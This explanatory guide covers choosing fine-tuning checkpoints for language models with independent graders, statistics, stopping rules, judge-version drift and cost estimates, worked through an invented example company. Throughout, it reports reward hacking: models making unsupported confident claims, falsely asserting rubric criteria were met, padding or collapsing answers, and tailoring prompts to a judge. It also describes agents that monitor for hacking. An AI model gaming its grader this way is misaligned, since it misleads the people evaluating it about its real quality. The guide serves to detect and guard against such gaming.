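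If the judge compares answers in pairs, it should see each pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order should count as a tie. Randomising the order instead takes half as many judgements but leaves more noise. The direction of the bias is hard to predict, even for a single judge. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini's majority verdict favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, order affected the same model's verdict on 329 pairs, and 273 of those favoured whichever came second.

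The customer then calculates the paired differences and their standard errors. A spreadsheet is enough for this, but *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that also handles grouped questions and multiple comparisons. When its developers applied it to a public leaderboard, a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not significant after correction.

Before settling on a checkpoint, someone should read answers on which the graders disagree. The most useful are those where the training grader scores a late checkpoint well above an early one and the independent grader does the reverse. Thirty answers are a reasonable start, because a random sample of that size has a 96% chance of including at least one example of a fault that affects one in ten of the disagreements.

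The reader should not know which checkpoint wrote each answer, and should note which grader was right and why. In the questionnaire, the training grader might have rewarded confident claims that the policy does not support, or the independent grader might be marking down correct answers for using an unfamiliar format. If the independent grader is wrong, the customer should correct it and rescore every answer, including the base model's. Changing only the scores that looked wrong would favour whichever checkpoint the reader had examined most closely.

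### An invented run

Suppose Copernicus trains for 300 steps and saves a checkpoint every 50. It has 225 selection prompts, and the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.3, so the standard error of their mean is 0.3/√225 = 0.02. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Step | Training score | Independent score | Gain over base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 0.44 | – |
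| 50 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.09 |
| 150 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 200 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| 250 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| 300 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.06 |

The training score would lead Copernicus to deploy step 300, but the independent grader ranks step 200 highest. From step 200 to step 300, the training score rises by 0.06 while the independent score falls by 0.07, or 3.5 standard errors. Step 300 therefore keeps only 46% of the best available gain in independent score (0.06 out of 0.13).

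The written rule selects step 150. Its score is 0.01, or half a standard error, below the best, while step 100's is two standard errors below. A service that kept only the three checkpoints with the highest training scores would have kept steps 200, 250 and 300 and deleted step 150.

If the independent grader were unbiased, step 200 would still be the better choice, because the checkpoint with the highest score is the most likely to be the best. Choosing the earlier checkpoint gives up an expected 0.01 for some protection against errors that the two graders share, which tend to grow as training continues. A customer with good reason to trust the independent grader, such as one with exact answers to check against, could reasonably write a rule that picks the highest score.

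Copernicus then tests step 150 once against the base model on 282 new prompts. Suppose the gain is 0.10, a little lower than on the selection set, as expected after choosing among six checkpoints. The standard error is 0.018, which gives a confidence interval of 0.065 to 0.135, so the checkpoint passes.

A checkpoint can pass even if its true gain is less than m. With the number of prompts given by the formula, any measured gain above 0.7m (0.035 in this case) puts the whole interval above zero. A customer could require the whole interval to lie above m, but a checkpoint with a true gain of exactly m would then pass only 2.5% of the time.

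The final test set corrects for luck in the choice of checkpoint but not for bias in the independent grader, because the same grader scores both the selection set and the final set. Where the stakes justify it, experts should compare the chosen checkpoint with the base model on some of the final prompts, as Goel and colleagues' experts did for research plans.

### Stopping after successive declines

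A customer who scores checkpoints during training can also use the scores to decide when to end the run. A common rule is to stop after k successive declines, meaning k scores in a row that are each lower than the one before. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents such a rule for companies that run many fine-tuning jobs on shared machines. When a job meets the rule, the system stops it, frees its processors and keeps its best checkpoint. The scores come from an evaluation that played no part in the reward.

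Zhang and colleagues tested EvalStop in a simulation with 200 jobs, about 80% of which used reinforcement learning against a learned reward model. In 60% of these reinforcement learning jobs, quality peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through training and then fell by 0.10 to 0.30. In the rest, it kept rising. With k = 2 and an evaluation after every 15% of training, EvalStop stopped 99% of the declining jobs and wrongly stopped 1.5% of the healthy ones. Of the jobs it stopped, 98% were declining. A simpler rule that stopped every job at 65% of its planned length wrongly stopped 64.5% of the healthy jobs.

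The results depended heavily on how noisy the scores were.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Stopped jobs that were declining | Declining jobs stopped | Healthy jobs stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 96.6% | 97.6% | 2.9% |
| 0.05 | 91.3% | 88.9% | 7.2% |
| 0.08 | 85.3% | 77.4% | 11.6% |
| 0.12 | 81.1% | 69.6% | 14.0% |

k and the spacing of evaluations have to be chosen together. EvalStop ended 127 jobs with k = 1, 93 with k = 2, 57 with k = 3 and two with k = 4. Evaluations came after every 15% of training and scores peaked late, so few jobs had time for four declines. Evaluating after every 5% of training saved 24% of the planned computing time, compared with 10% at the standard 15% spacing and less than 1% at 30%.

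These figures are probably optimistic for a real run. The training curves were synthetic, and the jobs divided clearly into those that declined sharply and those that kept improving. The evaluation score was true quality plus random noise, whereas a real independent grader also has biases. Real declines can be much smaller. In the weak-grader run by Mahmoud and colleagues, the HealthBench score fell by 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1.

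Plateaus are another difficulty, and the simulated healthy jobs had none. If quality is level and the scores vary independently, any three successive scores have a one-in-six chance of being in descending order. Over six checkpoints, the chance of at least two declines in a row is 51%. Stopping on a plateau does no immediate harm, but it prevents any later improvement.

Requiring a minimum decline is safer. For example, the customer could stop when the latest score is more than two standard errors below the best so far. In the invented run, step 250 is 1.5 standard errors below the best and step 300 is 3.5 below, so this rule stops at step 300, as does the rule with k = 2. Neither rule shortens a 300-step run, but either would halve a run planned for 600 steps.

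Even this rule can trigger by chance, and each checkpoint gives it another opportunity. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested a monitor that repeated an ordinary significance test each time a new score arrived, and it raised a false alarm in 75% of the simulated streams in which nothing had changed. The risk is smaller for a training run with six or ten checkpoints because it involves far fewer tests.

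Stopping a run early saves money, but a customer who has kept all the checkpoints can let it finish and still deploy an early one.

### When no checkpoint beats the base model

If the chosen checkpoint fails the final test, the customer should keep the base model with its improved prompt rather than try the runner-up on the same final set. Each further attempt gives a worthless checkpoint another 2.5% chance of passing, and trying all six could raise the overall chance to about 14%.

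A failed test can mean that there is no useful gain or that the test was too small to find one. With a standard error of 0.018, a measured gain of zero gives an interval from −0.035 to 0.035, which rules out a gain of 0.05. A measured gain of 0.03 gives an interval from −0.005 to 0.065, which includes both zero and 0.05, so a useful gain is neither confirmed nor ruled out. In the second case, the customer can collect a new final set, with its size fixed in advance, and test the same checkpoint again.

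The scores from the selection set help to explain the failure.

| Pattern on the selection set | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Training score rises, independent score is flat or falls from the start | The training grader rewards the wrong things | Read the disagreements, repair the grader and train again |
| Both scores are flat | The reward gives the model little to learn from, or the base model is already close to its limit | Check how often answers to the same prompt get different scores |
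| Both scores rise, but no checkpoint overtakes the well-prompted base model | Training taught the model what better instructions could have told it | Keep the base model, or train again starting from the better prompt |
| The first checkpoint is the best and later ones are worse than the base model | Quality peaked before or near the first save | Train again with earlier and closer checkpoints |

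The two graders may also apply different standards, as Mahmoud and colleagues' judges did with and without the rubric. If they do, the customer should ask the people who will use the answers which standard fits the job.

### When the best score is noise

Checkpoints from one run are often nearly equal in quality, so the highest score may be due to chance. In the invented run, the standard error of the difference between two checkpoints is 0.02, which implies a standard error of about 0.014 for each score. If all six checkpoints were equally good and their errors independent, the best and worst scores would differ by 0.036 on average, and by more than 0.057 only one time in 20. The actual difference is 0.09, so at least some of the checkpoints differ in quality.

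Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how much of a checkpoint's apparent advantage holds on new questions. In 75 training runs, they chose the checkpoint that was most accurate on half of the test questions. It beat the last checkpoint by 1.33 percentage points on that half but by only 0.05 on the other half, a difference indistinguishable from zero. In a separate analysis of 60 runs on maths problems, increasing the selection set from 32 examples to more than 300 improved the chosen model by 0.32 points. Even then, the chosen model was no better on average than the last checkpoint.

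Supervised fine-tuning has no grader for the model to exploit, so quality is less likely to collapse late in training. Chang and colleagues' results therefore apply better to reinforcement runs with an accurate training grader than to runs with a weak one.

Noise can also be large in reinforcement runs. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models*, trained three very small models on maths problems and compared several ways of choosing a checkpoint. For one of the models, Qwen3-0.6B, checkpoints selected by validation reward averaged 52.5% on a set of 50 competition problems, compared with 47.5% for the last checkpoint. But those 52.5% scores had a standard deviation of 13.9 points across the three repetitions. On a different set of 500 problems, selecting by validation reward gave 75.4% and using the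 last checkpoint gave 75.1%.

Disagreement between independent judges can also be a sign of a plateau. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) compared three settings of a training reward using judges from two model families. The judges ranked the settings differently, which the researchers took to mean that the choice of setting hardly mattered.

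When several good checkpoints are tied, the customer can take the earliest, or the one with the shortest answers if length affects cost. The customer should specify the tie-breaking rule in the document written before training. A customer who searches through categories of prompts for one where a favourite checkpoint does best is likely to find one by chance.

### When the judge changes version

A provider may replace a hosted judge model during a comparison. Zhang and Yang had successive versions of three open-weight judges score the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. If prompt scores have a standard deviation of 0.3, a shift of that size is 0.10, larger than the difference between any two checkpoints in the invented run.

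The order of the proposals also changed. When Qwen 3.6 replaced Qwen 3.5, 37% of the proposals in the top 30% dropped out of that group. About 25 of those 37 percentage points were noise that also appeared when one version scored the proposals twice. The change from Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 was worse, because the new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, even though it still wrote a specific rationale for each.

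Customers cannot assume that a newer judge is stricter or more accurate. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that the update from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 shifted the severity of essay marks by 45 points, and the next update shifted it by 133 points in the opposite direction. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found no robust gain in accuracy between successive MiniMax releases.

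The safest response is to rescore all the saved answers with one version of the judge. In the invented run, six checkpoints and the base model each answered 225 prompts, so there are 1,575 answers to rescore. Correcting the old scores is less reliable, because no single adjustment can restore the order of the checkpoints if the judge now weighs qualities differently.

Before rescoring, the customer should test the new version of the judge on an anchor set, a collection of answers with human labels. In Li's method, the answers and labels stay fixed, so any change in the gap between the judge's scores and the labels must come from the judge. Zhang and Yang propose a test that takes about 200 calls to the judge. They would reject a new version if more than half its scores are identical or if it barely separates good work from flawed work. They recommend rescoring if the ranking has changed by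 more than ordinary noise, and a simple correction if all the scores have moved together.

They chose these thresholds after seeing some of their results, but the test gave sensible diagnoses for two later pairs of commercial models. For one pair, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, it correctly detected that GPT-5.5 was stricter but underestimated the shift, at 0.45 standard deviations on the anchor set compared with 0.73 on a larger pool. An anchor set is therefore better for deciding whether to trust a new version than for calculating an exact correction.

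### When the prompts or the grader lose their independence

Reusing a selection set for one training run after another inflates the best score, much as Hu and Tang found with repeated rounds of selection. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives the example of 50 equally good models, each with a true accuracy of 86%, tested on the same 200 cases. On average, the best will appear to be 91.2% accurate. A customer who trains eight times and saves six checkpoints each time would have nearly as many models to compare, with 48 checkpoints.

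Researchers often make this mistake too. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) points out that the results reported for RoBERTa, a well-known language model from 2019, came from the same validation data used to pick its most accurate checkpoint.

The customer can avoid the problem by replacing some or all of the selection prompts between training runs. The final test set needs replacing once its result has affected a decision about training, even if nobody looked at the individual answers. If the customer changes the grader because the model failed the final test, then tests again on the same prompts, the final set becomes another selection set.

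Customers with too few prompts for two separate sets can use repeated splits. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fix the list of candidates, choose the best on one part of the data, measure it on the rest, and repeat this with many different splits. The average score estimates how well the selection procedure works on new prompts, not how well a particular checkpoint does, because the chosen checkpoint may differ between splits.

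The independent grader can also lose its independence. If it proves more accurate than the training grader, the customer may want to use it as the reward in the next run. That could be a good decision, but the customer then needs another independent grader. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) states that the evaluation judge's scores did not affect the reward, answer selection or model updates. Even so, both judges came from the Qwen3 family, so they may have shared some errors.

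By contrast, *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) supports choosing checkpoints by held-out reward from the same judge that supplied the training reward. The paper acknowledges that this judge had not been checked against humans or other judges.

A grader can influence training without being the whole reward. The customer might give it a small weight in a multigrader, use it to filter the training examples, or copy its comments into the training grader's prompt. Instructions alone can convey a judge's preferences to a system. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system that revised its own prompt to score higher with a judge. After one revision adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, the share of explanations that the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's precision at identifying defects did not improve.

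## Signals that need no second grader

An independent grader takes effort to choose and check, and it has its own biases. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of a good checkpoint in the model's own probabilities and in the training logs, since a model that has learned a trick may differ measurably from one that has learned the task. In one set of experiments, such a signal picked checkpoints almost as well as a panel of three strong judges.

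### The self-internalization gap

During training, the grader sees the rubric but the model does not. If training works, the model should gradually learn to write, without the rubric, the kind of answer it would write with the rubric in front of it. Mahmoud and colleagues measure this with the self-internalization gap. At each checkpoint:

1. Put the question's rubric in the model's instructions and sample ten answers.
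2. Record the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) that the model gives each answer with the rubric in place.
3. Remove the rubric and have the same model score the same text again.
4. Subtract, and average over all answers and questions.

gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with the rubric)

The gap is normally negative because the model generated the answers with the rubric. It moves towards zero as the model depends less on the rubric. With its sign reversed, the gap estimates the per-token KL divergence between the model with the rubric and the same model without it.

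Suppose Copernicus's model, given the rubric, writes a three-token answer. For simplicity, the probabilities with the rubric are the same at both checkpoints.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Average log-probability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the rubric | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.34 | – |
| Without it, step 50 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.94 | −0.60 |
| Without it, step 200 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.57 | −0.23 |

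At step 50, a token is typically 55% as likely without the rubric as with it (e^−0.60). By step 200, the figure is 79%.

Mahmoud and colleagues calculated the gap on 300 questions in each of their four main runs. Within each run, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of the panel's peak. With the weak graders, the gap stopped closing around the middle of training, while the training score kept rising almost to the end. With the strong graders, the gap kept closing until the last checkpoint.

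The method also worked on larger models trained with the weak medical grader. The gap and the panel's score peaked at the same step for the 7B and 14B models, and the gap peaked 75 steps before the panel's score for the 32B model. Checkpoints chosen by the gap scored at most 0.13 points below the panel's peak, compared with up to 1.81 points below for those chosen by training score.

The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because almost anything that rises early in training and then levels off will correlate with the panel's score. For example, the curve 1 − e^(−step/100) never falls and contains no information about the model, yet its correlation with the ten panel scores listed for the weak-grader medical run is 0.98. The position of the peak is better evidence, although the panel's scores at steps 250 and 350 of that run were almost identical (0.3789 and 0.3792), so the exact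 match for the 7B model was partly luck. All the models came from the Qwen2.5 family, with one run per setting.

The gap could also close because the answers written with the rubric got worse and came to resemble those written without it. To check this in both weak-grader runs, the researchers had the panel score the answers written with the rubric. The scores stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science, far above those of ordinary answers at every checkpoint. This is reassuring about those runs, but a customer without a panel could not repeat the check.

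Longer answers can't explain why the gap changed differently in the two medicine runs. Answers grew to 4.1 times their original length under the weak grader, where the gap stalled, but to only 2.8 times under the strong one.

The medical run with the strong grader shows the gap's most serious limitation. The gap kept closing until the end of the run, so selecting by it would pick a late checkpoint, but judges working without the rubric mostly preferred the untrained model to the final one. This is expected from the method's design, because the rubric defines the answers the model is supposed to approach. If the rubric ignores errors or excessive length, the gap can close while both get worse.

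### Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection

Nguyen and colleagues proposed Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection (UGCS) in November 2025. It uses only what the training program has already computed, so it needs no new answers or validation set. The researchers reason that average reward depends heavily on routine questions, whereas rewards on hard questions better show whether a model has learned something general.

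For each checkpoint, UGCS looks back over a window of recent training steps. It measures the uncertainty of each answer as the average log-probability per token with the sign reversed, then averages this over the answers to each question. The checkpoint's score is

score = average reward on the p% of questions with the highest uncertainty

In the main experiments, the window was 100 steps, with eight questions per step and eight answers per question. With p = 3, only 24 of those 800 questions determine a checkpoint's score. Uncertainty comes from the model at that point in training, so a question can count as hard early on and easy later. The answers come from the steps before the checkpoint, so the score describes recent versions of the model rather than the exact version the customer would deploy.

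The researchers trained their three very small models on each of three sets of maths problems, saved ten checkpoints per run and tested the selected ones on four benchmarks. They compared UGCS with choosing by training or validation reward, taking the last checkpoint, and averaging only the highest rewards in the window. For the three training sets, UGCS came first or tied for first in 6, 9 and 5 of 12 comparisons. The table averages the reported accuracies over the nine combinations of model and training set.

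| Benchmark | UGCS | Training reward | Validation reward | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 39.1% | 38.3% | 38.2% | 37.6% |
| AMC 2023 | 23.1% | 19.6% | 19.8% | 20.4% |
| OlympiadBench | 10.5% | 10.0% | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| Minerva Math | 6.7% | 5.8% | 6.3% | 6.7% |

The largest gain is on AMC 2023, which has only 50 problems, so one problem is worth two points. The next largest is on MATH-500, which the researchers had used to choose p for each combination of model and training set. That choice gives UGCS an advantage there and means the results did depend on labelled test questions. On the other two benchmarks, UGCS beat the last checkpoint by an average of only 0.2 points. For customers who can't tune p, the researchers recommend 3 for weaker models and 10 for stronger ones.

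These experiments all used maths problems with known answers, so they don't show what happens when a model can fool the grader. UGCS changes which questions count but still takes the rewards from the training grader. If Copernicus's model learned to make confident claims that the policy does not support, and the judge accepted them on hard questions too, the rewards on those questions would rise and UGCS would favour the later checkpoints.

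A model usually writes a well-practised trick with high probability, which lowers the measured uncertainty, so questions answered with the trick might at first drop out of the hardest 3%. That protection would disappear once the trick worked everywhere. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a model that increasingly claimed to have met the rubric even when the required derivation or explanation was missing. Regrading lowered its score from 0.83 to 0.42. By step 600, all eight answers received full credit on 41% of questions. With so much false credit, selecting the uncertain questions would probably not recover the true order of the checkpoints, but nobody appears to have tested UGCS on such a run.

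### Agreement between checkpoints

Chang and colleagues tested another label-free method in their experiments on supervised fine-tuning. Every checkpoint answers the same questions, and the method selects the checkpoint that most often gives the most common answer. On maths problems, this beat choosing by validation loss by 0.85 percentage points. It beat the last checkpoint by 0.15 points, but the 95% interval ran from −0.08 to 0.37, so there may be no real difference between the two.

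The method is easy to apply to Copernicus's three labels but not to its explanations, because a correct explanation can be worded in many ways. In reinforcement fine-tuning, it can also favour the wrong checkpoints. If the model learns an exploit at step 100 of a 300-step run, most checkpoints share it, and the method will rate them above the early ones that don't.

### Warning signs in the training logs

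Customers often watch answer length to catch a model padding its answers to please a judge, but useful detail also makes answers longer. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained models on legal and financial questions with a range of graders. Under every grader, good or weak, answers grew from about 2,000 tokens to 4,900 on average, close to the limit of 5,000. The researchers say they cannot tell from these figures whether the growth was useful elaboration or exploitation.

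Assuming that longer outputs are a sign of reward hacking can lead to a worse model. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), reinforcement learning with a rubric lengthened the model's reasoning from 7,626 tokens to 10,481 and its answers from 1,492 to 2,569. The researchers suspected reward hacking and added a length penalty, which cut the reasoning to 4,012 tokens. Training without the penalty had raised the benchmark score from 22.8 to 24.6, but with the penalty the score was 20.9, lower than before reinforcement learning, so at least some of the extra length had been useful.

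A sudden change in length is more informative. In one of Plesner and colleagues' medical runs, the average answer shrank from 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token at step 49, and the model ended up worse than it started. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports a drop to nine tokens in a model that had to pick the better of two research ideas. The reward recovered after the drop, because the model could still earn it by writing only the label in the required format. The researchers call this reward hacking, but a customer who wants only the label might not mind, so a sudden drop in length isn't always a problem.

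Steady answer length doesn't guarantee quality either. Plesner and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B with a copy of itself as the grader. Its answers grew little or slowly, but it scored 0.08 on hard medical questions, half the untrained model's score.

**Reasoning tokens.** Some models write out their reasoning before the final answer, and OpenAI reports the average number of reasoning tokens they use. Its guide describes a drastic change in this number as a sign that the model is responding to the reward. The model may be earning the same reward with less reasoning, or a higher reward with more. Neither change is reliably good. As with the reward, the validation average is steadier to follow than the training average. In OpenAI's sample log, the model averaged 3,330 reasoning tokens on the training batch and 1,949 on the validation set at the same step.

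**Separate scores.** When a grader combines several scores, OpenAI reports each one as well as the total. Suppose Copernicus's explanation score rises from 0.50 to 0.80 while its label score falls from 0.80 to 0.70. The total rises from 0.65 to 0.75, even though the model now gets ten more labels wrong in every hundred. The label score deserves particular attention because it comes from an exact check, which is harder to game than a judge.

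A customer can do the same with a rubric by grouping its criteria. By the final checkpoint of Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with a strong grader, the share of all criteria met rose from 29% to 43%. It rose from 26% to 60% for safety disclaimers but fell from 59% to 53% for constraints, such as not inventing eligibility rules. The researchers' own judges produced these figures, and a weak training grader might have missed the fall.

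Separate scores can't expose a fault that falls between the parts, such as an explanation that contradicts its own label.

**Training loss.** Loss, the quantity the training program minimises, is a less direct measure of quality than the reward. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, a rule that stopped jobs when the loss levelled off caught 38% of the declining jobs and wrongly stopped 25% of the healthy ones. These rates partly reflect the simulation's design, which gave both groups loss curves that level off at similar points.

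**The text of the answers** is the most informative part of a log. Wang and colleagues, who planted flaws in the CHERRL graders, built an agent that reads the prompts, answers, rubrics and training scores, but not the clean score or the planted bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses what trick the model has learned, counts how often the trick appears and narrows down when it began. The agent's best version found hacking in all six hacked runs. It dated the start to within 16 steps in five of them and to within 82 in the sixth. Two simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed three of the six.

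This agent is a second model that examines the training grader's work, so it is closer to an independent grader than to a number in a log. It can alert a customer to a problem near step 90, but it does not rank the checkpoints by quality. Because all six runs contained hacking, the test also doesn't measure how often the agent raises false alarms.

### What hosted services make available

A customer can calculate the self-internalization gap only if the interface returns log-probabilities for text the customer supplies, not only for text the model has just written, because the second measurement scores the same answer under a different prompt. UGCS needs the reward and log-probability of each answer sampled during training.

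OpenAI's documented training metrics cover average rewards, separate grader scores, token counts, errors and timings, but not log-probabilities. Its evaluation runs recorded individual answers and grades, though only for validation prompts. These outputs are not enough for either method. Bedrock's documented validation graphs cover reward and answer length, which are enough only for the simpler checks. Customers of any hosted service should run a small test job to confirm that they can get the data before relying on either method. Customers who train an open-weight model on their own machines can record everything both methods need.

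Checkpoint agreement needs only answers, so it works wherever the customer can send prompts to several checkpoints, as on Bedrock.

### Narrowing the shortlist

The self-internalization gap is the strongest candidate for narrowing the choice, but it may not narrow it much. If the panel's peak can be 100 steps away from the gap's, the shortlist should include every checkpoint within 100 steps of the gap's peak. In a 300-step run with a checkpoint every 50 steps, a gap that peaked at step 200 would leave five of the six checkpoints on the shortlist. The gap narrows the choice more in a long run with many checkpoints. With the same spacing, a 1,000-step run would have at most five of its 20 checkpoints on the shortlist.

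UGCS is a reasonable way to choose between checkpoints when the training grader checks exact answers and the customer has no spare questions for validation. When the training grader is a judge model, UGCS is subject to the judge's errors and should not be used to remove any checkpoint from the shortlist. The other log figures are most useful for deciding which answers to read, such as those from just before and after a sudden change in length.

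None of these signals can replace the independent grader. They do not measure whether a checkpoint is better than the well-prompted base model, and they cannot detect a quality that neither the rubric nor the reward includes. A customer who can get only a few independent judgements should therefore use them on the base model, the shortlisted checkpoints, and one early checkpoint in case the shortlist is wrong.

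## What the check costs and when it pays

For a task like Copernicus's questionnaire, thousands of verdicts from judge models cost a few hundred dollars. The staff time needed to prepare the judges and rate answers by hand costs more. Whether an independent check is worth running depends mostly on that time and on how much harm a worse checkpoint would do in use.

### The training bill

OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* prices o4-mini training at $100 per hour. The charge covers time spent generating answers, grading them, updating the weights and running validation, but not time spent on queues, data checks or safety tests. If the grader is a judge model, its tokens cost extra.

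The step in OpenAI's sample log took 731 seconds, so 20 such steps would take 4.1 hours and cost $406. The judge model read 120,741 prompt tokens in that step, at 241 per answer, so it graded 501 answers and would grade about 10,000 over the whole job. At the current price of GPT-6 Sol, one of OpenAI's mid-priced models, grading those 10,000 answers would add about $19.

The training rate is now only a reference price. OpenAI's price list from autumn 2026 still includes it, although OpenAI scheduled o4-mini for shutdown in October. Microsoft lets existing customers train o4-mini until at least April 2027 and run the resulting models until October 2027. Microsoft pauses a job when its cost reaches $5,000, about 12 times the cost of OpenAI's sample job.

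Validation is a surprisingly large part of this bill. In the sample log, it took 102 of the 731 seconds and covered only about twenty answers. At $100 per hour, that is $2.82, or 14 cents per answer. A larger validation set would probably cost less per answer, because the service processes answers in parallel. Validating less often saves money but leaves the customer fewer checkpoints to choose from, because OpenAI saved one at each validation step.

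Pausing a job to save an extra checkpoint adds little to the bill, but it takes time. OpenAI charges for the work done up to the pause and then only for the work done after training resumes. In the guide's example of a complete job, queueing and setup take an hour and the final safety tests take half an hour, all free of charge. If each pause involves similar steps, five pauses could add about 7.5 hours.

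### The bill for the check

The number of judge calls is

judge calls = models compared × prompts × judges

Testing six checkpoints and the base model on 300 prompts with three judges takes 7 × 300 × 3 = 6,300 judge calls. The costs in the table are estimates based on 1,500 input tokens per call, enough for the instructions, the policy, the question and the answer, and 500 output tokens, including any reasoning. The prices are OpenAI's standard rates.

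| Judge model | Price per million tokens, in / out | Cost per call | Cost of 6,300 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.0004 | $2.52 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.008 | $50 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $0.04 | $252 |

A cross-family panel would use only one of these models. CloudZero, which sells software for tracking cloud costs, reports that Anthropic's Fable 5.1 has the same list price as GPT-6 Astra. If the third judge also has that price, the panel costs $252. OpenAI charges half as much for its slower Batch and Flex options, which suit this work because it doesn't need immediate replies.

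Detailed rubrics make grading more expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues' medical rubrics averaged about 26 criteria per question, and each judge marked all of them in one call. If such a call used 4,000 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens, it would cost 11.5 cents at Astra's price, and 6,300 calls would cost $725. Marking each criterion in a separate call, with 3,000 input tokens and 100 output tokens each, would raise the total to about $5,700. In a test on medical answers, separate marking changed the judges' agreement with experts by less than 1.5 points, so the extra spending would probably bring little benefit.

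Generating the answers to be graded also costs money. OpenAI charges $4 per million input tokens and $16 per million output tokens for a fine-tuned o4-mini, so an answer with 1,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens costs 3.6 cents. The 2,100 answers in this comparison would cost about $76.

**Hosting.** Microsoft charges by the hour for each deployed fine-tuned model, even if nobody uses it. An older Microsoft price for GPT-4o mini was $1.70 per hour. At that rate, six checkpoints cost $41 for four hours but $7,344 for a 30-day month, so forgetting to remove them could cost more than the rest of the check. Microsoft has also offered a Developer Tier that hosts a fine-tuned model free for 24 hours. Customers who can use it and collect all the answers within that time pay only for tokens.

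**Staff time.** These examples assume that an hour of a qualified person's time costs $100. Doctors and lawyers may cost several times as much, which would raise the totals in proportion. Suppose the staff spend 20 hours in total: eight writing the grading prompt and parser, five rating 100 answers to calibrate the judges, two and a half reading disagreements, and four and a half on the analysis.

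| Part of the check | Cost |
|---|---|
| Generating 2,100 answers | $76 |
| Hosting six checkpoints for four hours | $41 |
| 6,300 judge calls at Astra's price | $252 |
| Final test of two models on 300 new prompts, with the same three judges | $94 |
| 20 hours of staff time | $2,000 |
| **Total** | **$2,463** |

Tokens and hosting account for $463, slightly more than the training charge for OpenAI's sample job. The total is about half of Microsoft's $5,000 limit. Having staff write new reference answers for all 600 prompts, at three minutes each, would add 30 hours and $3,000. A judge that can check answers directly against the security policy may not need reference answers.

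Checking a second training run costs less because the customer can reuse the parser, the grading prompt and most of the calibration. But OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027, so a customer who used either as a judge will have to rescore the old answers with another judge before comparing them with new ones. If the customer has saved every answer, rescoring requires paying only for judge calls, not for generation or hosting.

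### Saving expert time by working in stages

Copernicus could have experts rate all 2,100 answers. At three minutes per answer, this would take 105 hours and cost $10,500. Copernicus could instead start with one cheap judge, use a panel on the best three checkpoints, and ask the experts to rate only the remaining two.

| Stage | What it covers | Judgements | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge at Sol's price | Base model and six checkpoints | 2,100 calls | $17 |
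| Three judges at Astra's price | Best three checkpoints | 2,700 calls | $108 |
| Experts | Last two checkpoints | 600 ratings, 30 hours | $3,000 |
| **Total** | | | **$3,125** |

This saves 70%, nearly all of it by having the experts rate 600 answers instead of 2,100. Using the full panel on every checkpoint would add only $127 and is usually better unless the rubric makes each call expensive, because a cheap judge may discard the best checkpoint in the first stage. If there is a 5% chance of that, the $127 is worth spending when the mistake would cost more than $2,540.

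The customer could cut the expert stage to 100 prompts, which would cost $1,000. If the paired differences varied as much as they did in Copernicus's invented run, the customer could reliably detect only differences of about 0.08 or more. That is enough to catch a serious error by the panel but not to separate two nearly equal checkpoints.

Staging matters far more when each answer takes a long time to assess. In Goel and colleagues' study, experts spent 225 hours comparing one checkpoint's research plans with the original model's. At $100 per hour, that would cost $22,500. Comparing six checkpoints in the same way would take 1,350 hours and cost $135,000.

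Expert review also delays deployment. Suppose a fine-tuned model would save Copernicus $300,000 a year compared with the base model, or about $5,800 a week. One expert would need most of a working week for the 30 hours of ratings, so the delay would cost more than the expert. Five experts could split the same 30 hours and finish in about a day. Copernicus could also deploy the panel's choice while the experts finish, if a bad answer would be easy to correct.

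### A better training grader or a separate check

A better training grader can improve every checkpoint, whereas a separate check only helps choose among existing checkpoints. The cost of the training grader rises with every answer sampled during training, while the cost of the check depends on the number of checkpoints and prompts.

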